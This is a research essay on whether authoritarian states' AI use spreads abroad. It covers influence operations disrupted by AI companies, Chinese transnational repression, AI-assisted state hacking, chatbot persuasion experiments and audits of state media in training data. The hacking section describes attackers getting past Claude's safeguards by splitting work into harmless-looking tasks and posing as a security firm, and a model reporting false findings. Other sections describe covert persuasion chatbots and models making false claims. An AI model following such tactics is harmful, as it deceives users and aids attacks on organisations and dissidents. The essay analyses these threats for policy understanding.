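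A restriction introduced soon after an official visit abroad was not necessarily inspired by that visit. Hall notes that Belarus tightened restrictions on internet access a week after Viktar Sheiman, then head of the presidential administration, visited China and met Communist Party officials. Officials rarely conceive, draft and pass a law within a week, so Belarus had probably already decided on it. Sheiman might have asked for advice on carrying it out, or the timing might have been a coincidence.

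Counts of officials who attend foreign seminars or police courses have the same problem. Attendance measures only contact, and governments that already want to censor are more likely to send people. To show that a course changed policy, researchers would need to find its methods in later laws or police manuals, and compare countries that attended with similar ones that were invited but didn't.

### The case that learning matters little

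Many researchers doubt that autocracies do much to make other countries autocratic. They argue that autocrats help one another for selfish reasons, take only the ideas that suit them and often lack the skills to apply them. In *The limits of autocracy promotion*, Way (2015) found that Russian attempts to influence politics in the former Soviet Union had at times caused instability and encouraged separatist conflicts, but found little evidence that they had made countries less democratic than they would otherwise have been. Comparing outcomes with what would have happened anyway is the right way to measure the effect of outside influence.

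*Russia's Neighborhood Policy and Its Eurasian Client States* supports the point about self-interest. Abkhazia, South Ossetia and Transnistria depend so heavily on Russia that it could dictate who wins their elections. Yet Russia has increasingly chosen not to, apparently because its interests there are safe whoever wins. A government committed to spreading autocracy would have little reason to hold back.

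Hall mostly agrees about motives. He thinks the idea of an "authoritarian international" working to make the world safe for autocracy goes too far, and points out that Central Asia's established dictatorships hardly needed Russian help to become authoritarian.

But governments can learn repressive methods from one another without anyone promoting them. Belarus could not impose its methods on Russia, and Nicaragua did not need Russia's permission to read its laws. So even if the evidence shows that Moscow's interventions achieved little, its example may still have influenced other governments.

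Governments with little technical skill can also control what people do online. Nicaragua rarely blocks websites, because it lacks the ability, yet by 2021 its score for internet censorship was worse than China's. A broad law and a few arrests can frighten people into censoring themselves. Uganda once taxed the use of social media, and people used VPNs to avoid paying. In 2021 it replaced that tax with a 12% tax on all internet data, which people can't avoid by using a VPN.

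Skill matters more for methods that depend on complex technology. In 2018 Russia tried to block the messaging app Telegram, which used Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The block disrupted online banks and shops across the country, while Telegram mostly kept working. Russia lifted the ban in 2020.

Governments can also learn the wrong lesson. Viktor Yanukovych, who became president of Ukraine in 2010, concluded that an earlier president, Leonid Kuchma, had tolerated too many rival clans. He shut them out, and they helped remove him when protests came. His government passed laws copied from Belarus and Russia during those protests and fell soon afterwards.

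These cases refute the strictest form of the containment claim, since foreign examples changed what some governments did, but not the most permissive form, because each government chose what to copy. Way's finding is still a serious reason to think that foreign examples often have little effect on whole political systems. A foreign example may give a government that already wants to repress a quicker or less clumsy way to do it.

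### What AI could change

Governments can now also learn from one another's use of AI. A study of Chinese police contracts found that facial recognition seemed to reduce unrest inside China, and foreign officials can read those findings. A clear success by a leading AI state could persuade other governments to build similar systems even if that state exported nothing, while a conspicuous failure could discourage them.

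A government can copy another's repressive goals and laws more easily than the system that carries them out. It can require companies to hand over data, for instance, but it may lack good records of its citizens, enough cameras, or people who can run the software. A language model that anyone can download would help with the shortage of skilled people, and officials could also use it for some of the advice they now seek from foreign colleagues. It would help less with missing cameras or poor records.

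Censorship may be easier to copy than street surveillance because it requires less equipment. Andrzejewski and colleagues cite a Chinese system that identified text for censorship with 91% accuracy, compared with 70% for older keyword-based programs. They also report that a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese social media company had been selling AI content moderation to Indonesia's government since 2017 and was in talks with other governments, including those of Egypt and India. These deals are sales of tools, but they show that governments were interested in automated censorship well before today's language models. China and Russia have relied on self-censorship partly because no government could read everything people posted, and AI lets governments check more of it.

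Timing could make early examples especially influential. China began controlling the internet before most of its people used it, whereas Russia did so seriously only after Russians had grown used to Western sites. Andrzejewski and colleagues conclude that control is harder to impose late, and AidData suggests that Uganda and Nicaragua could therefore adopt Chinese-style censorship more easily than Turkey or Serbia. If the same holds for AI assistants, governments that copy restrictions while few people use the assistants would meet less resistance. But the argument relies largely on comparing China with Russia, which also differ in many other ways.

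Governments may also copy AI policing that doesn't work. An authoritarian state has a strong incentive to advertise its successes and hide wrongful arrests, so foreign officials may see a safer city and credit the cameras. The people who live under the copied system could then lose their privacy without getting the promised drop in crime.

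## Company reports of AI-assisted operations against people abroad

Operations abroad, unlike sales and learning, can disprove even the most permissive form of the containment claim, because no government chooses to let foreign police threaten its residents. But these operations count as spillovers from domestic AI only if the people or tools behind them also help control the population at home, and several of the best-documented cases have no such link.

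Much of the recent evidence comes from American AI companies, which publish reports on accounts they have banned. Many of these accounts belonged to influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts by a state or its agents to shape opinion abroad.

### What an AI company can see

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can examine what a suspicious user typed and what the model produced. It doesn't allow access from China or Russia, so operators there connect through VPNs, and investigators need other clues to their location. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes users who posed as a Hong Kong consultancy but wrote in the simplified characters typical of mainland China, mostly during mainland business hours.

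The investigators then search the internet for the text or images that the model produced. An exact match connects a ChatGPT account to accounts on X or Facebook. At an OpenAI forum event, two of the investigators said they also use AI agents to find suspicious patterns.

This method is more reliable for showing what an account did than who was behind it. OpenAI can often name a country but not an organisation, and in some cases it can't tell a government office from a contractor.

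OpenAI can examine little or nothing of what operators do with other companies' models. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with any AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that more and more of the operators the company caught were using several models, so OpenAI may see only part of an operation.

One such case began in October 2025, when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned much of what it knows about the campaign from this second request.

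The number of operations OpenAI exposes is therefore a poor guide to how many exist. It probably understates China's activity in particular, because Chinese operators have good models of their own. Estimates from social media platforms are also uncertain. X's head of product has alleged that China controls 5 to 10 million accounts there, but Ohlberg (2026), who reports the allegation in *Outsourcing Influence*, doesn't vouch for the figure.

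AI companies also have commercial and political interests in this subject. In a June 2026 report, OpenAI exposed Chinese accounts that criticised American data centres, which the company wants to build in large numbers. CyberScoop pointed out that OpenAI isn't neutral on data centres, but added that the company didn't blame foreign propaganda for Americans' opposition to them. Outsiders can check the public posts in such reports but not the prompts.

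### Grading how far a campaign spreads

OpenAI grades many of these campaigns on a six-point scale created by Ben Nimmo, now an investigator at the company. *The Breakout Scale* bases the grade only on evidence that researchers can observe as soon as a campaign appears, mainly where its content spreads and who repeats it.

| Category | How far the campaign spreads | Example that OpenAI reported in 2026 |
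|---|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform | Chinese accounts criticising American tariffs |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or one community on several | Iranian social media comments |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms | Posts supplied by Rybar, a Russian network |
| 4 | Mainstream media | Iranian articles under false names |
| 5 | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people | A Russian hoax involving schools in Peru |
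| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None |

The scale measures exposure, so a campaign can reach a high category without changing anyone's mind. Ratings can also be wrong. OpenAI (2025) revisited a Category 3 rating that it had based largely on a Russian operation's apparent partnerships with British websites. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, and other researchers had since shown that the partnerships were probably fictional.

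A campaign that doesn't need a large audience can get a misleadingly low rating. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* proposes a framework that also covers operations in which fake people join a community and build relationships there. Anthropic, which found one such operation in 2025, has called for new measures for the same reason.

For campaigns that do want a large audience, a message's reach seems to depend more on which account posts it than on who wrote it. A user connected to Rybar generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers. The least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Six tweets are a tiny sample, but using a language model to write thousands of messages doesn't in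 itself give people a reason to follow the accounts that post them.

### A Russian research centre and seven Iranian journalists

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, which covers one operation from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators targeted several Latin American countries, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They also tried to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia.

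The Russians secretly ran an organisation called the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on relations between India and Latin America. The operators used the false name "Mia Clark" to hire and pay researchers, according to *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026). OpenAI found more than 60 articles from the centre. Many contained original research by local staff who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians.

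The same operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that some of the false claims spread widely enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

The operation's most successful hoax took place in Peru. The operators said they had posed as education officials in Lima and emailed schools, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Ukrainians admire Bandera as a fighter for independence, but his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the story then reached the Polish press, and that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament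 suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

Because of that reaction, OpenAI rated the operation Category 5, the first time it has given that rating to an operation it disrupted. The rating depends heavily on one politician, who may have held the same views before reading about Peru. The operators also claimed successes that weren't theirs, so their reports to their superiors are weak evidence of what they achieved.

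The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under the false names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million followers on Facebook. The British site Middle East Monitor ran at least 21 of them, according to NBC News, and later removed the authors' pages. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which drew few likes, views or replies.

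OpenAI thinks a company for hire may have run the Iranian campaign, but it could not identify the company or its client, or show that the Iranian government was responsible.

AI seems to have helped the Iranian operation more than the Russian one. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have struggled to write articles that legitimate outlets accepted. The Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. OpenAI concluded that both operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI has exposed 30 covert operations in two and a half years. Those that got into real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts.

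Other Russian operations in 2026 followed a similar pattern. A pro-Russian campaign in Africa placed articles by "Dr Manuel Godsin", who supposedly had a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found his name on 53 articles but no credible evidence that he exists. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" in Israel. Lautman says the institute published copied research and credited articles to people who hadn't written them.

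These operations affected people abroad without their governments' consent, but they are poor evidence of spillovers from domestic AI use. The operators used an American model, and these accounts do not show that they also monitored or censored people in Russia or Iran. The operations would be possible even if neither country used AI at home.

### The baseline before generative AI

The best study of whether such campaigns change votes concerns an operation from before language models could write convincing posts. In a 2023 paper in *Nature Communications*, Gregory Eady and colleagues examined the Twitter accounts that Russia's Internet Research Agency used during the 2016 American presidential election. They surveyed nearly 1,500 American Twitter users several times during the campaign and identified which Russian posts could have appeared in each person's feed.

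Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure to posts from Russian accounts and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or voting. Just 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of it was among strong Republicans, who were already likely to vote for Donald Trump. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's feed contained about four posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

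This is strong evidence against a large effect from those tweets. It doesn't cover Russian activity on Facebook or the hacking and release of Democratic Party emails, and a survey of this size could miss an effect large enough to matter in a very close election. It also can't show whether the later publicity about Russian interference reduced Americans' trust in elections.

Eady and colleagues found that the posts they studied mostly reached people who already agreed with them and had to compete with far more domestic news. Generative AI makes such posts easier to write, but it doesn't directly remove either obstacle. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) similarly concludes that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but that their influence on public opinion remains uncertain. AI could make more difference if it made each message more persuasive, which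 experiments could test.

### Chinese police who work at home and abroad

The Chinese cases are much more closely connected to domestic control. The user who targeted Takaichi also asked ChatGPT to edit regular reports on "cyber special operations", a programme for silencing critics inside and outside China. One draft claimed that 300 operators in the user's province worked on both Chinese and foreign platforms. Other reports mentioned similar teams in other provinces.

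According to these reports, the operators had made millions of posts on Chinese networks such as Weibo and WeChat and tens of thousands on foreign ones. Most of their effort was therefore domestic, and foreign work appears to have been a sideline for the same organisation. They used AI to monitor and profile people, translate and write, and had experimented with the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5 on their own computers.

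If these reports are accurate, staff who control opinion at home are also working against people abroad. OpenAI couldn't confirm the staffing figures or the use of Chinese models, but it found public activity that matched several of the user's other claims, including a rare hashtag from the campaign against Takaichi.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that the company banned. Users in one group asked for risk assessments of protests, petitioners and crowd movements in Shanghai, which sounds like police work. They also generated political cartoons and comments for foreign readers in English, Italian and Japanese. One user called the social media accounts they ran a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a discussion. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution these users worked for.

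The other group probably belonged to a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. Its staff posed as Americans and blamed data centres for high electricity bills. They also pretended to be Chinese immigrants in the United States and encouraged a former Chinese police officer living there to criticise American policy on YouTube.

Few people saw any of this. The videos attacking Takaichi had at most four views each by late November 2025, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. According to one of the user's reports, a unit had made more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (0.3%) had more than 300 shares or comments. OpenAI put the tariff campaign in Category 1, and CyberScoop reports ratings of 1 and 2 for the two June campaigns.

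A state doesn't need a domestic censorship force to run campaigns like these, as the Russian operations show. But a government that already employs thousands of people to post and report content at home can assign some of them to foreign targets at little extra cost. That could explain why Chinese units keep publishing posts that almost nobody reads.

### GoLaxy

The Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy, a Beijing company. In 2025, researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of GoLaxy's internal documents, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security has since published them as *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to a New York Times article copied in the AI Incident Database, the company publicly advertises that it analyzes public opinion for Chinese companies and the government. Privately, it claimed that its "Smart Propaganda System" could also change public opinion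 on the government's behalf.

The system is supposed to collect a person's social media posts and build a profile of their values, emotions and vulnerabilities. A language model would then play an invented person who talks to the target and adapts to the replies. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* reports that GoLaxy had files on about 2,000 American public figures and at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

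The documents are better evidence of what GoLaxy wanted to sell than of what it achieved. A company seeking government contracts has reason to exaggerate, and someone could compile a file on a member of Congress entirely from public information. GoLaxy denied the allegations, although sections of its website disappeared after journalists asked for comment. Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* quotes the Vanderbilt researchers, who wrote that GoLaxy's active operations seemed to be limited to the Indo-Pacific.

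The link with domestic control is clearer in GoLaxy's case. According to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), the company planned similar monitoring for Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang. Two of its partners were already on an American trade blacklist for their part in human rights abuses in Xinjiang. Beijing considers Taiwan part of China and may regard this as domestic security work, but people in Taiwan elect their own government and did not agree to the monitoring.

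In *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas*, Benson and Goldstein (2026) see GoLaxy as part of a system in which the Chinese Academy of Sciences develops surveillance technology and then creates companies to sell it. Geedge, which exports web firewalls, also came out of the Academy. Chinese equipment abroad could in principle let Beijing secretly collect foreigners' data, but Benson and Goldstein say the Geedge files don't show this happening.

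### Critics who have left the country

A campaign meant to frighten one person can do harm even if almost nobody sees it. Such campaigns are common in transnational repression, in which a state watches, threatens or attacks its critics in other countries.

The case of Li Ying, a Chinese artist in Italy, shows how policing at home can extend abroad. Li, known on X as "Teacher Li", uses the site to post news of protests in China, much of which he receives from people inside the country. Chinese police have questioned some of his followers. The user who wrote reports on "cyber special operations" also described efforts to harass Li. OpenAI found an X account that posted nine replies to one of his tweets in January 2025, with insults and accusations of spying. Ten months later, the same account joined the campaign against Takaichi.

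The activity that OpenAI exposed in June 2026 targeted Li again. Staff at the contractor for provincial governments asked ChatGPT for public information about him and for comments insulting him. The model refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks, but the staff could still have written their own or used another model. The campaign had not silenced Li by the end of November 2025, when his account was still active.

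Other critics may have suffered more. In August 2023, fake obituaries and photographs of a gravestone spread online, suggesting that the dissident Jie Lijian had died. The ChatGPT user later claimed that the police operation had created them. The user also described officers posing as American immigration officials to warn a dissident, apparently in the United States, that their public statements had broken the law. Other tactics involved critics' families, for example by putting up hostile posters near their homes.

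The user also claimed that operators had provoked the commentator Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. By late November 2025, X had restricted his account, and a search for his name returned impostor accounts instead. OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints caused the restriction. If they did, the operators had used X's automated moderation to censor someone outside China.

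These operations began before Chinese police had today's language models. In 2023, the US Department of Justice charged 34 Chinese police officers over a campaign of fake accounts and threats against dissidents in the United States and elsewhere. AI may let the same staff follow more people and write to them in more languages, but nobody has measured how much more repression results.

Freedom House counted 1,219 physical incidents targeting people abroad between 2014 and 2024, such as killings, abductions, assaults and deportations at another state's request. They involved 48 governments and took place in 103 countries. China was responsible for 272 of them, or 22%, more than any other country. The count leaves out online harassment and threats to relatives, which are probably far more common, and doesn't show which incidents involved AI.

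China's repression of critics abroad shows that domestic policing does not always stay inside a country's borders. The evidence that AI plays a part is thinner, since it depends partly on one user's reports that the police relied on AI to monitor and profile people. The number of people affected abroad could be small compared with the number under surveillance inside China, so the more cautious claim, that the effects stay mostly within the country, could still be true.

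### State hacking

Hacking also doesn't need a large audience to succeed. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its model Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The hackers broke into a small number of them.

Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only four to six important decisions in each attack. The hackers got around Claude's safeguards by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as secret.

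The share of work done by AI measures how much labour the hackers saved, and they might have broken into the same organisations without it, only more slowly. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing too few technical details for others to check its account. Anthropic is the only party that could see how Claude was used, and it benefits when people believe its models are powerful, though admitting that spies used them hardly helps it.

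Other hackers have used models that their developers can't easily withdraw. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team reported an attack on government officials with malicious software that used Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, to write its commands. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to a Russian military intelligence group, and nothing suggests that China's government was involved.

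By autumn 2026, hackers were also using teams of AI agents. Bot Mutiny cites a report by the news site BleepingComputer that a Chinese-speaking attacker attacked South Korean banks using Claude agents and an AI security-testing tool. The attacker's language isn't evidence that they worked for the Chinese state, and criminals have obvious reasons to attack banks.

State hacking with AI is a danger to other countries, but the known cases provide little evidence about domestic use of AI. The Chinese group used an American model, and nothing suggests that it relied on data or software from Chinese policing. A state that had the best models itself would no longer need a foreign company's permission to use them, and that company's investigators could no longer see what the state's hackers were doing.

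## Experiments on whether AI-written messages change opinions

Many of the AI-assisted campaigns that OpenAI exposed reached almost nobody, so they provide little evidence of how the messages would affect readers. Experiments can measure this because researchers have participants read the messages.

Researchers typically recruit people online and ask how much they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assign each person to receive a message written by an AI model, one written by a human, or no persuasive message, and ask the question again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any later difference between them comes from the message or from chance.

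If the average answer rises from 50 to 53 in one group and stays at 50 in the other, the effect is 3 points. Everyone may have become slightly more supportive, or 3 people in 100 may have gone from total opposition to total support, so a 3-point effect doesn't mean that 3% of people changed their vote. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

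The comparison with a human message matters most here, because a propagandist who had no AI would still write something.

### Propaganda written with and without AI

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared six articles from covert campaigns that probably served Russia or Iran with articles that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, wrote on the same topics. The study surveyed 8,221 Americans in December 2021 and found GPT-3's articles very persuasive, though slightly less so than the originals. Among people who hadn't read an article on a topic, 24.4% agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version and 47.4% of those who read the original.

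Agreement reached 52.7% when the researchers improved the instructions to GPT-3 and counted only the best of its three articles on each topic. But they picked the best articles using the survey results, which a propagandist wouldn't have in advance, and some of those articles may have scored highest by chance.

A real campaign later made the same switch on DC Weekly, a Russian-linked website that posed as an American news outlet with invented journalists. The site used to copy articles almost word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. Around 20 September 2023, it began using GPT-3 to rewrite other outlets' stories. The operators carelessly published some of the model's notes, including a note that the article favoured Republicans and Trump.

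In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) compared the site before and after it started using AI. With AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its more active period before the switch. That baseline leaves out the two months just before the switch, when output had slumped, and including them would have made the increase look bigger. The site also covered a wider range of topics. Wack and colleagues couldn't rule out that new staff or money arrived at the same time as the AI.

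They then showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets increased agreement with the articles' main claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference could have been chance, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. The older articles were copied from professional partisan writers, so the AI was matching their work rather than what the Russian operators could have written themselves.

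DC Weekly used AI to publish more articles of about the same quality. That probably helped it look like a real news site, which was useful for spreading hoaxes. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated its false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Russia didn't need a lead in AI to do this, because the site used an American model.

### Conversations with a chatbot

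Unlike an article, a chatbot can answer a reader's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*, tested how well such conversations persuade people, in experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and open models from the Llama and Qwen families. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions 52% more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

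The effects were large by the standards of political persuasion. The average set-up moved opinion by 9.4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move it by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed.

They also measured how much each change to a model added:

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
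| A newer GPT-4o in place of an older one of about the same size | 3.5 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts persuasion (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to give facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Tailoring arguments to the individual | 0.4 |

Larger models are more persuasive, but good training and instructions make more difference than size. The second model in the table learned from 56,283 earlier conversations which replies changed people's minds. It made a Llama model small enough to run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government well behind the leaders in AI could use the same method.

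The result for tailored arguments is also relevant to domestic surveillance. Profiling people and tailoring messages to them, as the Chinese company GoLaxy offered to do, added less than half a point in these experiments. Much richer personal data might add more. But a state doesn't seem to need files on its own citizens or foreigners to build a persuasive chatbot, since the researchers trained theirs on conversations with paid volunteers.

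The most persuasive models made the most factual claims, and many of those claims were wrong. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, its accuracy was 62%, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling a Llama model to invent information made it no more persuasive, so falsehood itself didn't seem to help. David Rand, one of the researchers, suspects that a model asked for ever more facts eventually runs out of true ones, which would matter less to a propagandist than to most users.

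### Votes in three countries

Opinions about a policy may be easier to change than opinions about a candidate. In a companion study in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for one side before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives the main results:

| Election | Participants | Average movement towards the candidate they opposed |
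|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | More than 2,300 | 3.9 points (Trump voters), 1.5 points (Harris voters) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | About 10 points |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | About 10 points |

The American figures are smaller, perhaps because most voters already had firm views of Trump. Even 3.9 points is about four times the effect of the traditional advertisements researchers tested in the two previous presidential elections. But Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote and mostly made them feel a little warmer towards the other side's candidate.

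Vargiu and Nai report that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In the British experiments, the figure for GPT-4o was similar, between 36% and 42%.

### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, researchers were testing newer models against professional persuaders and competitive debaters. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved it by 4.6 points more. Professional fundraisers did slightly worse than the debaters. The models also raised more than three times as much extra money for Save the Children as fundraisers who had worked for a company that collected for the charity.

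The models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models' replies to roughly human length and speed, the models only tied with debaters who had trained against AI. Participants were poor at noticing false claims.

This suggests that AI makes a bigger difference for conversations than for articles. Without AI, Russian operators could copy articles from RT, but they could not have hired enough fluent English speakers to argue with a million Americans one at a time.

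Most of the effect wears off, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. An election campaign would have to reach people shortly before they voted, or keep talking to them.

### Foreign models and declared motives

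*The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin* (2026) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, in which believing that a chatbot came from a rival country did not make it less persuasive. If that holds elsewhere, a Chinese assistant would lose little influence abroad by being openly Chinese. But people may still be more suspicious of an exposed state campaign, because news that a foreign government wrote a model's instructions is a stronger warning than the model's nationality.

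Knowing a chatbot's motive does seem to matter. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in Britain talked to a recent OpenAI model that argued for a set position. The model was less persuasive when people were told that it intended to persuade them. Disclosure doesn't remove the effect altogether, since participants in the *Nature* study were persuaded even though they knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

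Merely telling people that a chatbot is an AI seems to make no difference to how persuasive it is. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot introduced itself to some Americans as an AI and to others as a human, and it was equally persuasive either way. A rule requiring chatbots to identify themselves as AI would therefore protect people less than a rule requiring them to declare their purpose, though covert foreign campaigns would ignore both.

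### Persuasion needs an audience

Participants in these experiments are paid to read the message or talk to the chatbot. Outside an experiment, they could scroll past the message, close the chat window or change the subject. They would also hear opposing arguments.

Chen and colleagues tested how many people would choose to talk to a political chatbot. They ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot, fewer than 1 in 100. The researchers calculated that showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would win over about 57,000 people. At the prices in their trial, that would cost roughly $4 million, which almost any government could afford. The estimate of 57,000 may be too high, because it assumes the chatbot works as well on people who respond to the advertisement as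 on paid participants.

The total effect of a campaign is a simple product:

people persuaded = people exposed × share of them who change their minds

The inputs in this table are invented to show how the two factors compare.

| Illustrative case | People exposed | Share who change their minds | People persuaded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert campaign with a tiny audience | 1,000 | 10% | 100 |
| Same campaign, twice as persuasive | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
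| Assistant that influences all its users | 100 million | 0.1% | 100,000 |
| Same assistant, if 1% of users raise the topic | 1 million | 0.1% | 1,000 |

Even in the last row, the assistant persuades ten times as many people as the original campaign, although each exposed person is 100 times less likely to change their mind.

In practice, messages also differ much more in reach than in persuasiveness, as Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but one message is rarely even tens of times as persuasive as another. In the British experiments, the best combination of model, training and instructions was only about 1.7 times as persuasive as the average one.

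An AI assistant's owner can't use it to change users' political views unless politics comes up in conversation. The best test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment with 3,160 people. Some used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks. Others used one that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The secret persuasion had little effect. Few users raise any given political topic, and an owner whose chatbot keeps raising it unprompted risks being caught and losing users.

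This experiment is more relevant to a state-controlled assistant than any of the survey experiments, because it measures exposure and persuasion together. It is evidence against large effects, but it can't rule out small ones. A chatbot that changed the mind of one user in a thousand would change about three minds in an experiment of this size, and 100,000 among 100 million users. The experiment also covered only one policy. An assistant that slanted its answers on many subjects, including ones its users knew little about, might have more influence over several years.

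Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, expect most people to keep consuming little political news, and think durably changing public opinion on a large scale will remain difficult. The evidence so far supports them. Better AI makes a conversation more persuasive, but weaker states can get much of the same benefit from open models and careful training, and none of these states can make foreigners take part in the conversations.

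Access to an audience is therefore the main constraint, and a lead in AI could help a state overcome it. People who would never read a foreign government's propaganda may still choose an AI assistant made in that country because it is the best or the cheapest. The leading state would gain more influence from a widely used assistant than from a slightly more persuasive one.

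## Audits of language models for traces of foreign state control

A government can shape what an AI assistant tells people abroad without owning the assistant or even trying to influence foreigners. Foreign companies may train their models on its propaganda, or its censorship rules may apply to a company whose models people use in other countries. Researchers audit models for both effects by putting the same questions to many models, or to one model in several languages, and comparing the answers. An audit can show that answers differ in a way that suits a government, but not how many people read those answers or believed them.

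### Chinese state media in training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) is the most thorough work on training data, with six studies, five of them about China. It starts with state-coordinated media, which is news text that a government has scripted or selected for publication. The researchers had 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought".

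They compared these articles with about 190 million Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, an open collection of web pages for training language models. They counted a match when two texts shared so many five-word sequences that one had probably copied from the other, or both from a common source. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, some 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%, while documents about football or the weather matched at roughly the overall rate.

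Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. A developer that excluded those sites from its training data would still collect most of this text, because other websites have copied it.

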